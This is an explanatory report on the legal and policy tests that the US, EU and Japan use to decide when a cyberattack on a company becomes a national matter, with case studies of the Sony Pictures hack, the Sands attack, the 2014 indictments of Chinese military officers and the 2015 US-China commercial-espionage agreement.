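The United States designates critical infrastructure by sector. The Washington Times (2024) lists communications, chemicals, manufacturing, the defence industry, energy, finance, health care, water, food and transport among the 16 sectors. A company can belong to a sector without directly supplying an essential service. The critical manufacturing sector includes makers of engines and turbines, so the invented company belongs to it even though it generates no electricity.

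The latest directive on the subject is National Security Memorandum 22, which President Biden signed in April 2024. It replaced a directive more than a decade old because the government's main concern had moved from terrorism to competition between states, including through hacking, according to *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

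The memorandum's standing is now uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *The Directive That Vanished While Everyone Kept Filing the Paperwork* (2026) drew attention to a footnote in a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to the footnote, by August the memorandum was under review and no longer on the White House's public website. The administration had neither repealed it nor announced a successor, so it is apparently still in effect.

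Each sector has a federal agency that helps manage its risks, as SecurityWeek notes. The Department of Energy does this for energy and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024) says that the Department of Homeland Security leads the whole effort and CISA coordinates it. The memorandum also directs intelligence agencies to share information with companies and others in the sectors. A turbine maker can therefore expect warnings and a contact in government, but in return it may have to follow more rules. Private companies own most critical infrastructure, and GAO reports that federal agencies have already issued numerous cybersecurity regulations for it.

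The most concrete new duty is to report attacks. Once CISA issues the final rule under a 2022 law, companies in the 16 sectors will have to tell it about substantial cyberattacks within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened (The HIPAA Journal, 2026). CISA proposed the rule in April 2024. It missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and a later target of May 2026, and promised the rule for September, according to Bureaucracy Times. The proposal would treat a substantial loss of confidentiality as reportable, so the turbine maker might have to report the theft even though nothing broke.

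Reporting a theft alerts officials sooner, but it doesn't commit them to act against the thief. Being in a listed sector doesn't guarantee that the government will defend a company's network, name its attacker or punish anyone. It doesn't guarantee a coordination group under PPD-41 either, because the special list of potentially catastrophic targets is much narrower than the 16 sectors. The same limits would apply to AI companies if the government adopted proposals to list AI as critical infrastructure.

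### The 2026 strategy

The current American strategy, the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), sets no threshold for treating an attack on a company as a national matter. It comes closest to a promise when it states that citizens, companies and allies "should not have to fend off" sophisticated military, intelligence and criminal adversaries alone. It also calls intellectual property theft one of the greatest threats to global economies, says the government will "impose consequences" on those who act against the United States, and reserves the right to respond outside cyberspace. A company could cite these statements to the White House, but the strategy does not specify how large a theft must be, who decides, or what the consequences are.

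The National Cyber Director had said an action plan would accompany the strategy. No plan appeared to have been released with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026).

In late November 2026, after weeks of outages and cyberattacks, the White House announced a further push in *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026). *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (Arcand, 2026), citing a White House official, reported the same day that CISA would lift limits on hiring and add hundreds of staff, the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council would reorganise their cyber teams, and the Justice Department and the FBI would announce a new "cyber defense initiative". These measures concern capacity, and none sets a test for when an attack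 on a company becomes a national matter.

### The European Union's "significant effect"

The EU adopted its cyber sanctions regime in May 2019. It lets member governments, acting through the Council of the European Union, freeze the assets of people and organisations behind a cyberattack and ban individuals from travelling to the EU. The attack must be an external threat to the EU or its member states, and it must have had a "significant effect" or, if it was only attempted, have been capable of one.

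The EU's rules are unusually specific about what can make an effect significant. The Council may consider:

- the scale and severity of any disruption to the economy, essential services, state functions or public safety;
- how many people, organisations and member states the attack affected;
- the economic loss, including through "large-scale theft of funds, economic resources or intellectual property";
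- the economic benefit to the attacker or to others;
- the amount or nature of the stolen data, and the nature of any commercially sensitive data that the attacker reached.

An attack need not meet all of these criteria, and the rules set no minimum sum. This test suits commercial espionage better than the others here. A European turbine maker could point to its $200 million loss, its rival's gain and the sensitivity of the designs, and it would not matter that its factory never stopped.

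The requirement of an external threat is a bigger obstacle. An attack from outside the EU can easily count as external, but it must also threaten a member state. The rules give examples of such threats, including attacks on critical infrastructure, essential services, state functions and classified information. A private manufacturer's design office does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The examples are not exhaustive, though, and the Council has read the regime broadly. Its first targets, in July 2020, included two Chinese nationals and a Chinese company that it linked to Operation Cloud Hopper, a campaign that took commercially sensitive data from multinational companies.

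The Council could do this without blaming the Chinese government, because the regime separates sanctions on individuals and companies from attribution to a state, which each member government decides for itself. That makes it easier to act when the link to an intelligence service is uncertain or awkward to publish. But the Council must agree unanimously to add a name, so a single government that doubts the evidence or sells heavily to the country behind the theft can block a designation, however large the loss.

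### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan's test is for stopping an attack rather than punishing one, as the American and European sanctions do. In May 2025 the Japanese parliament passed legislation on active cyber defence, which takes effect in stages up to 2027. It requires infrastructure operators to report intrusions and lets the government analyse certain communications data passing through Japan from or to other countries. It also allows the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to enter and disable servers that attackers are using, including servers abroad.

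The police may act against a server when there is an urgent need because leaving it alone could cause serious harm to life, body or property. They normally need advance approval from an independent oversight commission, and they must consult the foreign minister before touching a server in another country. If investigators caught the intruders halfway through copying the turbine designs, the police could argue that $200 million of the company's property was in danger. Once the designs have been stolen, there is usually no urgent harm left to prevent.

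Japan's test for using the military is much stricter. The prime minister may call on the Self-Defense Forces when an exceptionally organised and planned attack from abroad targets important computers, mainly those of public bodies, infrastructure operators and parts of the defence sector. The attack must be likely to stop or degrade those computers in a way that is hard to repair and would gravely endanger the security of the nation and its people. The military's particular skills must also be necessary. Turbine manufacturing is not one of Japan's designated infrastructure sectors, and even if it were, a theft that left every computer running would not meet the test.

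### The turbine theft under each test

| Test | Who decides | Result for the turbine theft | What a pass would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPD-41, significant cyber incident | National Security Council committees and federal agencies | Discretion: harm to the whole country is doubtful | A joint coordination group |
| Executive Order 13694, theft of business information | US Treasury, consulting Justice and State | Passes on the type of harm if the motive was commercial; discretion on the threat to the country | Freezing assets and barring dealings |
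| Executive Order 13694, infrastructure and disruption | US Treasury, consulting Justice and State | Fails: computers and services kept working | Freezing assets and barring dealings |
| US critical infrastructure sectors | Federal government, by sector | Passes: turbine makers are in a listed sector | Help and reporting duties, but no response against the attacker |
| 2026 US cyber strategy | Nobody named | No test to apply | Nothing specific |
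| EU cyber sanctions | Council of the European Union, unanimously | Probably passes on significant effect; discretion on the threat to a member state | Freezing assets and banning travel |
| Japan, police action | Police, with the oversight commission's approval | Discretion during the copying; fails afterwards | Disabling the attackers' server |
| Japan, military action | Prime minister | Fails: no loss of function | Disabling the attackers' server |

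Meeting one of these tests permits officials to respond but does not oblige them to punish the attacker. The Treasury did not use Executive Order 13694 for more than a year. In June 2016, *Obama's Cyber Executive Order Remains Unused* (Martin and Inserra, 2016) pointed out that the government had spent about $760,000 on the order in its first six months without sanctioning anyone under it. The first designations came in December 2016, mainly in reply to Russia's interference in the election. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act comes closest in American law to imposing a duty. It directs the president to sanction those he identifies as responsible for certain thefts of trade secrets, but allows him to waive the penalties.

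Officials have reasons to want this freedom. Sanctions over the turbine designs might expose an intelligence source or upset a trade negotiation worth far more than $200 million. But a foreign intelligence service can also read the tests and reasonably bet that nobody will use them.

If the Treasury decides to do nothing about the turbine designs, the manufacturer cannot use either of the 2025 American orders to make it act. Each order contains a standard clause saying that it does not create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural", that anyone could enforce against the government.

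## Why did the United States answer the Sony Pictures hack as a national matter?

When hackers wrecked Sony Pictures' computers in November 2014, the American government had not yet written its sanctions order for cyberattacks or its definition of a significant cyber incident. Without either, President Obama's officials had to decide whether an attack on a Hollywood studio concerned the whole country. Within six weeks, they had publicly blamed North Korea and imposed sanctions on it. These were the first U.S. sanctions over a cyberattack on a private company, according to the law firm Venable's *New Sanctions Imposed on North Korea Following Cyber Attack*.

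### The attack and the film

Sony planned a Christmas Day release in American cinemas for *The Interview*, a comedy in which the CIA recruits two television journalists to assassinate North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un. North Korea's official news agency began objecting in the summer, threatening a "resolute and merciless response", and in October the North Korean government sent a warning to the US National Security Council. Shields's *Criminal Complaint* (2018), a sworn statement by an FBI agent, describes these protests and the hack.

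The hackers were at work by September. They sent malicious software to Sony's employees and to people connected with the film. After getting into the network, they explored it thoroughly. The program they eventually released contained the names of about 10,000 Sony computers.

On Friday 21 November, senior Sony employees received an email demanding "monetary compensations" for unspecified damage. The following Monday, people logging in saw a message from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace and heard gunshots and a scream. Malware erased files that the computers needed to run and left thousands of them useless. Sony disconnected between 7,500 and 8,000 workstations from the internet to stop it spreading.

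Over the next few weeks the hackers published unreleased films, financial records and personal information. On 5 December they told employees to sign a statement against the company or their families would be in danger. Three days later they publicly demanded that Sony stop showing "the movie of terrorism". On 16 December they threatened cinemas showing the film, warning people to stay away and to "Remember the 11th of September 2001".

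By 18 December Sony had cancelled the release. Its chairman blamed the cinemas, which he said had refused to run the film.

The FBI named North Korea on 19 December. That afternoon, in the White House's *Remarks by the President in Year-End Press Conference* (2014), Obama called Sony's cancellation of the film's release a mistake and promised to respond "proportionally", at a time and in a manner of his choosing. In a CNN interview recorded that day and broadcast on 21 December, he said the hack was not an act of war but "an act of cyber vandalism that was very costly, very expensive". Sony released the film after all on 24 December, online and in a small number of cinemas.

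### Destruction, coercion and speech

A film studio was an unlikely candidate for national protection. Nobody relied on Sony's computers for electricity, wages or medical care, and the studio's parent company was Japanese. The government could have left the case to the FBI and Sony's lawyers.

The White House held daily meetings about the Sony hack with senior intelligence, military, diplomatic and law enforcement officials. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest* (2014), held the day before the FBI blamed North Korea, Earnest said that Obama considered the hack "a serious national security matter" regardless of who was responsible. The administration was therefore treating the hack as more than an ordinary crime before it publicly accused any state.

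Officials gave three main reasons. A senior official gave two of them in a call with reporters on 2 January 2015, saying the attack "clearly crossed a threshold for us for its coercive and destructive nature", as Sillers reported for the American broadcaster PBS. The official did not say how much coercion or destruction would cross the threshold again, but that description distinguishes the Sony hack from the quiet copying of company files, which involves neither.

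The third reason was free speech. The FBI accused North Korea of trying to harm an American business and "suppress the right of American citizens" to express themselves (Levine, 2014, *FBI Blames North Korea for Sony Hacking*). At his press conference, Obama argued that if a dictator could stop a satirical film, he might next try to stop a documentary or a news report, and producers might begin to censor themselves to avoid trouble. On CNN, he asked whether the network would stop reporting on North Korea if hackers broke into CNN's computers.

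Under this argument, the studio's size and economic importance hardly matter, because the people who stood to lose were other film-makers, journalists and their audiences, most of whom had nothing to do with Sony. The same case for national protection could be made for a small publisher but not for a much larger manufacturer of engine parts.

Obama was defending a national principle, but he did not think the country was under military attack. He compared the hack to a burglary in which someone smashes computers and steals disks, and told CNN that the country should handle such attacks much as it handles crime, while taking them very seriously when another state sponsors them. He wanted companies to carry on, as Boston had when it held its marathon again after the 2013 bombing.

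### A sanctions order written for North Korea

On 2 January 2015, Obama signed *Executive Order 13687* (Federal Register, 2015). In it he cited North Korea's "destructive, coercive cyber-related actions during November and December 2014", its violations of United Nations resolutions and its human rights abuses, but did not name Sony.

Obama had a legal reason for combining these complaints. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, an American president can freeze foreigners' assets after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. No such emergency covered cyberattacks in general until April 2015, when Obama signed Executive Order 13694. But the United States had declared an emergency over North Korea in 2008 and had already widened it once, so in January 2015 Obama widened it again.

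Because the order concerned a country, it did not require anyone to identify the hackers. The Treasury could freeze the assets of any North Korean government agency, any official of the government or the ruling party, and anyone who gave them material support, whether or not they had taken part in the hack. The order also barred these people from entering the United States.

The Treasury first sanctioned three entities and ten individuals. SecurityWeek reported that the entities included the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main intelligence organisation. According to Reuters' *U.S. slaps more sanctions on North Korea after Sony hack* (2015), some of the individuals worked in Iran, Syria, China, Russia and Namibia, and officials said the targets were not directly implicated in the hack. The United States was therefore punishing the North Korean state for what it believed the state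 had done.

This approach was quick, but the administration could not have reused the order against hackers working for China or Iran. North Korea was already under several rounds of American sanctions and did almost no business with the United States, so American companies had little to lose and the order probably added little pressure on North Korea. Obama might have hesitated longer to sanction a country that bought American aircraft and held American debt.

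### The internet outage

In late December, before the sanctions, North Korean websites went offline for nearly ten hours. North Korea's National Defence Commission blamed the United States. American officials would neither confirm nor deny causing the outage, according to KSL's *US slaps sanctions on North Korea after Sony hack*, though they pointed to media reports that North Korea had shut down its own internet. One official told reporters it was possible that "they did it to themselves", as quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Obama Imposes New Sanctions On North Korea In Response To Sony Hack*.

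The White House called the sanctions "the first aspect of our response", which, taken literally, means the outage was not an American response. But Earnest had said on 18 December that the government might not disclose everything it did, so the phrase may have referred only to actions it was willing to acknowledge.

Staying silent about North Korea's internet outage had some advantages for Washington, whoever caused it. North Korea's leaders could suspect an American attack, and no American official had to defend one in public. But other governments could learn very little from this silence about what the United States would do the next time hackers badly damaged a company.

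### Was it really North Korea?

The FBI's *SONY Investigation, Federal Bureau of Investigation Update* (2014), published on 19 December, gave three technical reasons for blaming North Korea. The program that erased Sony's data resembled others that the FBI had linked to North Korean hackers, down to specific lines of code. It also contained internet addresses that had been in contact with known North Korean infrastructure. The tools were similar to those used in a March 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media companies. Krebs on Security (2014) noted that the FBI had more evidence but said it could not disclose all of its sources and methods.

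Some security experts were not convinced that North Korea was responsible. Hackers copy one another's code and route attacks through other people's computers, so none of the three reasons was conclusive by itself. The first email to Sony asked for money and did not mention the film. North Korea denied involvement, although a spokesman suggested that the hack might be a "righteous deed" by its supporters.

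Sam Glines, the head of the security company Norse, told CNN that North Korea was "unequivocally" not responsible for orchestrating the attack. His colleague Stammberger told the Daily Beast that disgruntled employees had carried it out in stages from as early as July, and that North Korea had only praised it afterwards. The blog Rogers Park Bench (2014) collected both statements. When Obama announced the sanctions, an official told ABC News that the government remained "very confident in the attribution", according to Good Morning America.

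The public got much better evidence in 2018, when the Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, with conspiracy. Courthouse News reported that prosecutors unsealed the 179-page complaint in September, three months after it was dated, and that the Treasury also sanctioned Park. Investigators had used about 100 search warrants to examine roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and sent about 85 formal requests for evidence to other countries.

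Shields connected the attack to North Korea in several steps. On 22 September 2014, two months before the computers failed, someone using a North Korean internet address scanned one of Sony's web servers. People later used the same address to log in to fake social media profiles that had sent malicious links to the film's actors and posted them on its Facebook page, promising nude photographs of celebrities. The links led to a hijacked server in the United States, which the hackers later used to send emails linking to stolen Sony data. The shared server connects the people who were trying to get into Sony with those who had its files.

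The FBI also connected the Sony attack to other crimes through code, accounts and devices that the hackers had reused. Shields alleged that the same group stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and wrote WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world in 2017 and demanded ransom. This overlap is hard to reconcile with Norse's theory, because an angry former Sony employee would have had no obvious reason to rob the bank.

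The case against Park personally is less direct. He had worked in China for Chosun Expo, a front company for the North Korean government, and signed emails there in his own name. The accounts he used for those emails had many links to the hackers' accounts, but Shields acknowledged that Park might have shared his with others. A complaint needs to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than the one for a conviction. North Korea is very unlikely to hand Park over, so a jury will probably never hear the evidence.

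In the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2020), made public in 2021, prosecutors charged two more men, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il. They alleged that all three belonged to units of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the agency the Treasury had put on its first list six years earlier. The indictment also supports the view that the hackers wanted to stop the film. On 2 and 3 December 2014, about two weeks before the public threat to cinemas, they sent malicious messages to employees of AMC Theatres, a cinema chain due to show the film. In 2015 they broke into Mammoth Screen, a British company making a television series about a nuclear scientist held prisoner in North Korea.

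Obama's attribution therefore looks right, but the public had to take much of it on trust for nearly four years. If his officials had waited until they could publish evidence this good, the next president would have had to respond.

### What law did the hack break?

Senator John McCain called the hack an act of war, as The Fiscal Times' *Obama Downplays Sony Hacking* (2014) reported. The legal question was whether it was an armed attack, which would have justified force in self-defence. In Just Security's *International Law and Cyber Attacks*, Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn Manual project, argued that it was not. The hackers had published secrets and destroyed data, and some computers could no longer start properly. This was costly, but most experts thought an armed attack had to cause serious injury or physical damage. A few would also have counted harm as severe as the collapse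 of a country's economy.

Schmitt also thought it highly unlikely that governments would call the hack a use of force. One of his reasons was the American position that every unlawful use of force is also an armed attack, the more serious category. Many governments would be reluctant to call the hack a use of force because doing so would give Washington an argument for military action. Lawfare, a legal publication, found his analysis persuasive but added that the conclusion might be different if the hackers had destroyed physical systems.

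He quickly dismissed the idea that North Korea had unlawfully intervened in American affairs, because disrupting a private company does not coerce a government over matters reserved to it. Obama's complaint about censorship therefore has little legal force. Earnest himself had said that the decision about the film was Sony's, not the federal government's. The United States protects free speech from government control, which made the hack feel like an attack on the country but also made it harder to describe as coercion of the state.

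Schmitt thought the best legal argument was that the hack violated American sovereignty, even though Sony was privately owned. If North Korean military hackers were responsible, the remaining question was whether the hack had done the kind of harm that violates sovereignty. The first group of Tallinn experts had agreed only that physical damage was enough. Schmitt thought it reasonable to also count manipulating computers in another country or planting malicious software on them.

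The case against the Sony hack did not need such a broad rule, because the attack stopped the company's computers from working, which is closer to physical damage than planting software that does nothing. *The 2014 Sony Hack and the Role of International Law* (2017), an article in the *Journal of National Security Law & Policy*, went further than Schmitt. It argued that the hack at least breached American sovereignty if North Korea was responsible, and that the whole campaign was arguably an orchestrated attack on the United States. A government that shares Britain's later view of sovereignty would reject even the claim that the hack breached sovereignty.

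On Schmitt's reading, the United States could have taken countermeasures, such as breaking into North Korean computers. Even if the hackers were not working for the state, North Korea might have been at fault for failing to stop them. But Schmitt thought the United States could not have pleaded necessity, because the attack had indisputably not affected any essential American interest.

Obama could treat the hack as a national matter without settling any of this, because entry bans and trade restrictions are usually lawful as retorsion. At his press conference he compared the rules for conduct on the internet to "the Wild West" and urged governments to agree on clearer ones.

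### The casino that got no such response

Nine months before the Sony attack, hackers carried out a similar attack on Las Vegas Sands, the world's largest gambling company. On 10 February 2014 they erased hard drives and froze servers that ran slot machines and loyalty programmes, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). They wiped three quarters of the company's Las Vegas servers, and the recovery cost about $40 million, according to Tablet's account of a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation.

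The likely motive was a remark by Sheldon Adelson, the company's chairman and main shareholder. At Yeshiva University in October 2013, he had proposed threatening Iran with a nuclear explosion over its nuclear programme. So the Sands attack also involved destruction and an apparent attempt to punish an American for what he said.

The official response to the Sands attack was very different. Obama neither promised to retaliate nor signed a sanctions order, and the government did not confirm Iran's role until 26 February 2015, more than a year after the attack. James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, told senators about it in his *Opening Statement to Worldwide Threat Assessment Hearing* (Clapper, 2015). He described the Sands and Sony attacks as the first destructive cyberattacks by states on American soil, and called Sony the most serious and costly cyberattack on American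 interests so far.

Destruction on the scale of the Sands attack was therefore not enough to bring a presidential response. Coercion may explain part of the difference. The attack on Sands punished Adelson for something he had already said, whereas the Guardians of Peace tried to stop a film's release by threatening the public, and for a few days they appeared to have succeeded.

Publicity probably mattered too. Sands did not reveal the extent of the damage, which became public only when Bloomberg Businessweek published its investigation in December 2014, according to The Hill's *Iranian hackers downed Adelson’s casino empire*. The hackers who attacked Sony published the company's secrets week after week, so the White House could hardly avoid questions about the leaks. The evidence against Iran may also have taken longer to assemble. Investigators working for Sands had blamed activist hackers,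 according to Reuters' *Las Vegas Sands' network hit by destructive malware in Feb* (2014).

Obama also had more to lose by confronting Iran than by confronting North Korea. His government was negotiating with Tehran over its nuclear programme throughout 2014, and in the CNN interview about Sony he defended those talks, saying they had stopped the programme from advancing. He had no comparable talks with North Korea to protect.

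## Why did the United States charge Chinese officers with stealing from companies?

In May 2014, six months before the attack on Sony, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking five companies and a trade union. The officers had allegedly read emails and copied files, but they had not wiped computers or threatened anyone. The Obama administration objected to the purpose of the spying, which it believed was to help Chinese companies compete.

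### What the officers allegedly stole

The five men (Wang Dong, Sun Kailiang, Wen Xinyu, Huang Zhenyu and Gu Chunhui) belonged to Unit 61398, a signals intelligence unit of the People's Liberation Army in Shanghai. The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* described these as the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. The alleged victims were the nuclear plant designer Westinghouse Electric, US Steel, the aluminium company Alcoa, the specialty metals maker Allegheny Technologies, the American subsidiaries of the German solar company SolarWorld, and the United Steelworkers union.

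All six targets were doing business with Chinese companies or in trade disputes with them, and the intrusions often coincided with a meeting or a ruling. In *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014), a federal grand jury alleged that Wen stole the passwords of at least 7,000 Allegheny employees on 13 April 2012. The board of Allegheny's joint venture with a Chinese state-owned steelmaker had met in Shanghai the day before.

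Westinghouse had signed contracts in 2007 to build four reactors for a Chinese state-owned nuclear company. It agreed to hand over some technology, but the contracts barred the buyer from using it for military purposes or in plants that competed with Westinghouse outside China. The two companies were still negotiating over further technology in May 2010, when Sun allegedly copied the designs for the plant's pipes, their supports and their routes through the buildings. A competitor with those files could have built a similar plant without paying for that part of the research, and the buyer could have escaped the contracts' limits.

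That winter Sun allegedly went back to steal the emails of Westinghouse's chief executive and other senior managers. The managers were discussing whether their customer might become a rival and how to negotiate a deal for more plants, which they hoped to sign during a Chinese state visit to Washington in January 2011. A buyer who had read those emails would have known Westinghouse's goals and strategy for the negotiation.

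SolarWorld was leading a complaint to the US Commerce Department that state subsidies were helping Chinese manufacturers sell solar panels in America below fair value. In May 2012, about two weeks before one of the department's rulings, Wen allegedly stole files from three executives. At least twelve more intrusions took place between then and late September. A competitor could have used the stolen production costs to work out how far to cut prices to hurt SolarWorld, and the cash flow spreadsheets to estimate how long the company could hold out. The hackers also took confidential legal papers that the Chinese side had no right to see, which could have helped Chinese manufacturers in the trade case.

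David Hickton, the federal prosecutor in western Pennsylvania, said the hacking "leads directly to the loss of jobs", according to NBC Los Angeles' *China Cyber Espionage Charges Tied to Solar Company With SoCal Office*. SolarWorld's American workforce had fallen from 1,100 to 700. But the Commerce Department had found that Chinese manufacturers were selling at unfairly low prices, and SolarWorld would have lost jobs because of those prices even without the hacking. The grand jury alleged only that the stolen files "would have enabled" a competitor to target SolarWorld, and did not identify any solar manufacturer that received them.

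The evidence that a Chinese company was involved is stronger in the steel industry. A Chinese state-owned steelmaker that US Steel was fighting in trade cases had hired Unit 61398 for computer work. The unit assigned Huang to build the steelmaker a "secret" database of intelligence about the iron and steel industries, including American companies.

### Spying for security and spying for profit

Obama explained the policy to American chief executives in September 2015 (White House, 2015). He said he understood that China would try to steal state secrets or records of his meetings, and that the United States would do everything it could to stop it. But he said stealing secrets from companies was "fundamentally different" and called it "an act of aggression that has to stop".

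The distinction matches the rules that American agencies follow, and it also suits the United States. American companies had a great deal of technology to lose, and American spies were, as Obama told the same audience, "still the best at this". A ban on commercial spying alone would protect the companies without restricting the spies much. An American agency could even break into a foreign company, as long as the aim was not to help a competitor.

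China had less reason to accept the distinction. The state owns many of China's largest companies, so a Chinese official might see little difference between helping the government and helping a state-owned steelmaker. International law did not oblige China to accept the distinction either, because it does not separate the two kinds of spying. The United States brought the 2014 charges under its own criminal law. Most of the 31 counts were for breaking into computers, planting malicious code and identity theft, while only one was for economic espionage and one for stealing trade secrets.

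Even in the 2014 case, the two kinds of spying overlapped. Wen allegedly stole emails about the steelworkers' campaign for American duties on Chinese goods, including their plans for what to do if Congress passed a bill they supported. Both Chinese exporters and diplomats preparing for trade talks could have used this information.

### Personnel files and fighter jets

The Obama administration soon had to apply its distinction to a theft from the government. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees. They took data from background checks on 21.5 million people, according to FCW's *Intel chiefs say cyber norms, deterrence strategy still elusive* (2015). The government bought the victims credit monitoring under a $133 million contract, which James Comey, the FBI director, compared to buying flood insurance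 for people whose neighbourhood had just burned down.

James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, named China as the leading suspect in the OPM breach but said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did," as quoted in Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China 'leading suspect' in OPM breach*. Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, called the files "a legitimate foreign intelligence target" and said that, given the chance to take the equivalent Chinese records, he would not have asked permission (Wittes, 2015, *Michael Hayden*). Lu Kang, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, complained that the Americans were blaming China while still investigating. "This is an absurd logic," he said, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. intelligence chief*.

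At a U.S. Senate hearing that September, Clapper said the files might help a foreign service identify American intelligence officers working under cover, and that he expected the damage to last for years. But he called the breach "theft or espionage" rather than an attack. The OPM files were probably worth more to a foreign spy than SolarWorld's price lists, and the theft affected far more Americans, but the administration did not indict anyone for it. The administration cared more about a theft's purpose than its size. It also had a practical reason not to bring charges, since they would have described work that American intelligence officers do themselves.

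The theft of military technology was harder to categorise. Senator Joe Manchin told the same hearing that two new Chinese fighter jets closely resembled the American F-22 and F-35. The deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, confirmed that China had stolen information from American defence contractors and that this information had helped it develop weapons. Clapper replied that this was espionage, that the United States practised it too, and that people in glass houses should not throw rocks. John McCain, the committee's chairman, called that "astounding".

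A few minutes later Clapper contradicted himself. He said a new agreement with China on commercial theft covered stealing data to give an advantage to Chinese commercial firms "or their defense industries". That would mean China had just promised to stop copying fighter designs, which by his earlier account was ordinary spying. The agreement's wording mentions only "companies or commercial sectors", but an arms maker can be a company with export customers, and the same materials and engine parts may serve fighters and airliners. A hacker can also copy the files before anyone in Beijing decides which kind of plane to build.

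### Charging people who will not stand trial

The Los Angeles Times (2014) reported that nobody expected arrests. The charges were still useful because they made evidence public. The grand jury released the officers' photographs, their online nicknames, their unit's street address and a list of internet domains they had used. One exhibit showed that the hackers typically switched their domains on when the business day began in Shanghai, off for lunch, and off again at closing time and over weekends. This pattern suggests a salaried job more than a hobby, though it doesn't prove that the hackers were soldiers. After the Sony attack, the public waited almost four years for evidence this detailed.

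Chinese suspects do sometimes travel abroad and get arrested, although that risk matters little to an officer who never planned to leave China. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, in 2018 after he went there to meet an engineer from an American aircraft engine maker. A jury in Ohio later convicted him. In 2025 Italian police arrested a man wanted by the United States over the Microsoft Exchange hack. In both cases, American prosecutors kept the charges secret until after the arrest. Publishing an indictment reduces the chance of catching the accused, because it warns them to stay in China.

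Finally, the charges set a precedent. John Carlin, then head of the Justice Department's national security division, said that state hackers seeking commercial gain "are not immune from the law", even when they act for their country. Officials presented the case as the first of several, according to The Washington Post's *Chinese military unit charged with cyber-espionage against US firms* (2014).

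One objection to charging foreign officers is that it reveals how they were caught. Members of Unit 61398 who read the indictment would have learned that investigators had detailed records of the unit's domain accounts, and could have moved to other services. Prosecutors can reduce this risk by using evidence from victims and ordinary service providers instead of from intelligence agencies' sources. They had plenty of such evidence in 2014, because the officers had routed some of their work through hijacked computers in the United States, including one in Kansas.

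Other countries can also copy the tactic. China, for example, can charge NSA employees with breaking Chinese computer law. The United States replies that it prosecutes commercial theft, which its own officers don't commit, but this distinction protects them only if China accepts it. In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin put three alleged NSA employees on a wanted list, accusing them of cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games rather than stealing trade secrets.

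The most common complaint is that indictments punish nobody. Admiral Michael Rogers, who ran both the NSA and US Cyber Command, told senators that indictments and sanctions were effective tools but might not be enough, because adversaries believed they had too much to gain from stealing intellectual property. An expert quoted by the Los Angeles Times thought the 2014 charges hurt China "somewhat", mainly through diplomatic trouble and loss of face.

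China called the charges unfounded and suspended a working group in which the two governments discussed cybersecurity. This reaction suggests that the publicity hurt, but the suspension also left Washington with one fewer place to raise its complaints. The indictment was more useful as evidence to support a demand than as a punishment, and the United States still needed a way to make China take that demand seriously.

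### The promise of September 2015

By the summer of 2015 Obama could use his new sanctions order against Chinese companies that profited from stolen secrets. He told chief executives that he was preparing measures to get Beijing's attention. Clapper credited the threat of sanctions with bringing a senior Chinese minister to the United States for talks shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit.

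On 25 September the two presidents announced what Obama called a "common understanding". Under the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". This covered trade secrets and other confidential business information. The two governments also agreed to:

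- answer each other's requests for help with investigating cybercrime, and report on the results;
- work together on norms for how states behave in cyberspace;
- hold talks between ministers twice a year, starting by the end of 2015, and set up a hotline for problems with those requests.

China had now accepted the American distinction in writing, but had not admitted violating it. "China strongly opposes and combats the theft of commercial secrets," Xi said in the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). He invited the Americans to send any information they had and asked them not to "politicize this issue". He also told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people.

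The promise did not cover spying on governments, so a second OPM breach would not have broken it, and it did not mention destructive attacks like the one on Sony. It was not a treaty, and Clapper knew of no specific penalties for breaking it. To prove a violation, the United States would have to show what the thief intended and that the Chinese government had known about the theft. If a hacker stole a turbine design for the Chinese navy, or sold it to a manufacturer without his superiors' knowledge, China would arguably not have broken the promise.

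Obama kept his sanctions in reserve and said the question was whether "words [are] followed by actions". When McCain asked Clapper whether he was optimistic, Clapper said "No." Work was slightly more positive, calling the understanding a way to test whether China was serious.

In November 2015 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, adopted nearly the same wording at their summit in Antalya, Turkey, agreeing that no country should conduct or support such theft. China had now made the promise to many governments as well as the United States, but the G20 text included no penalties either.

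### The APT10 case

Researchers disagree about how much Chinese commercial theft fell after 2015, but American prosecutors found cases of it. In 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of a Chinese internet security firm with hacking, and said that they had stolen files between December 2015 and March 2016, including some that contained trade secrets. If the three were working for the Chinese government, it had broken its promise within about six months.

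The government made that accusation openly in December 2018, when it charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two members of the hacking group APT10 who were not uniformed officers. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security.

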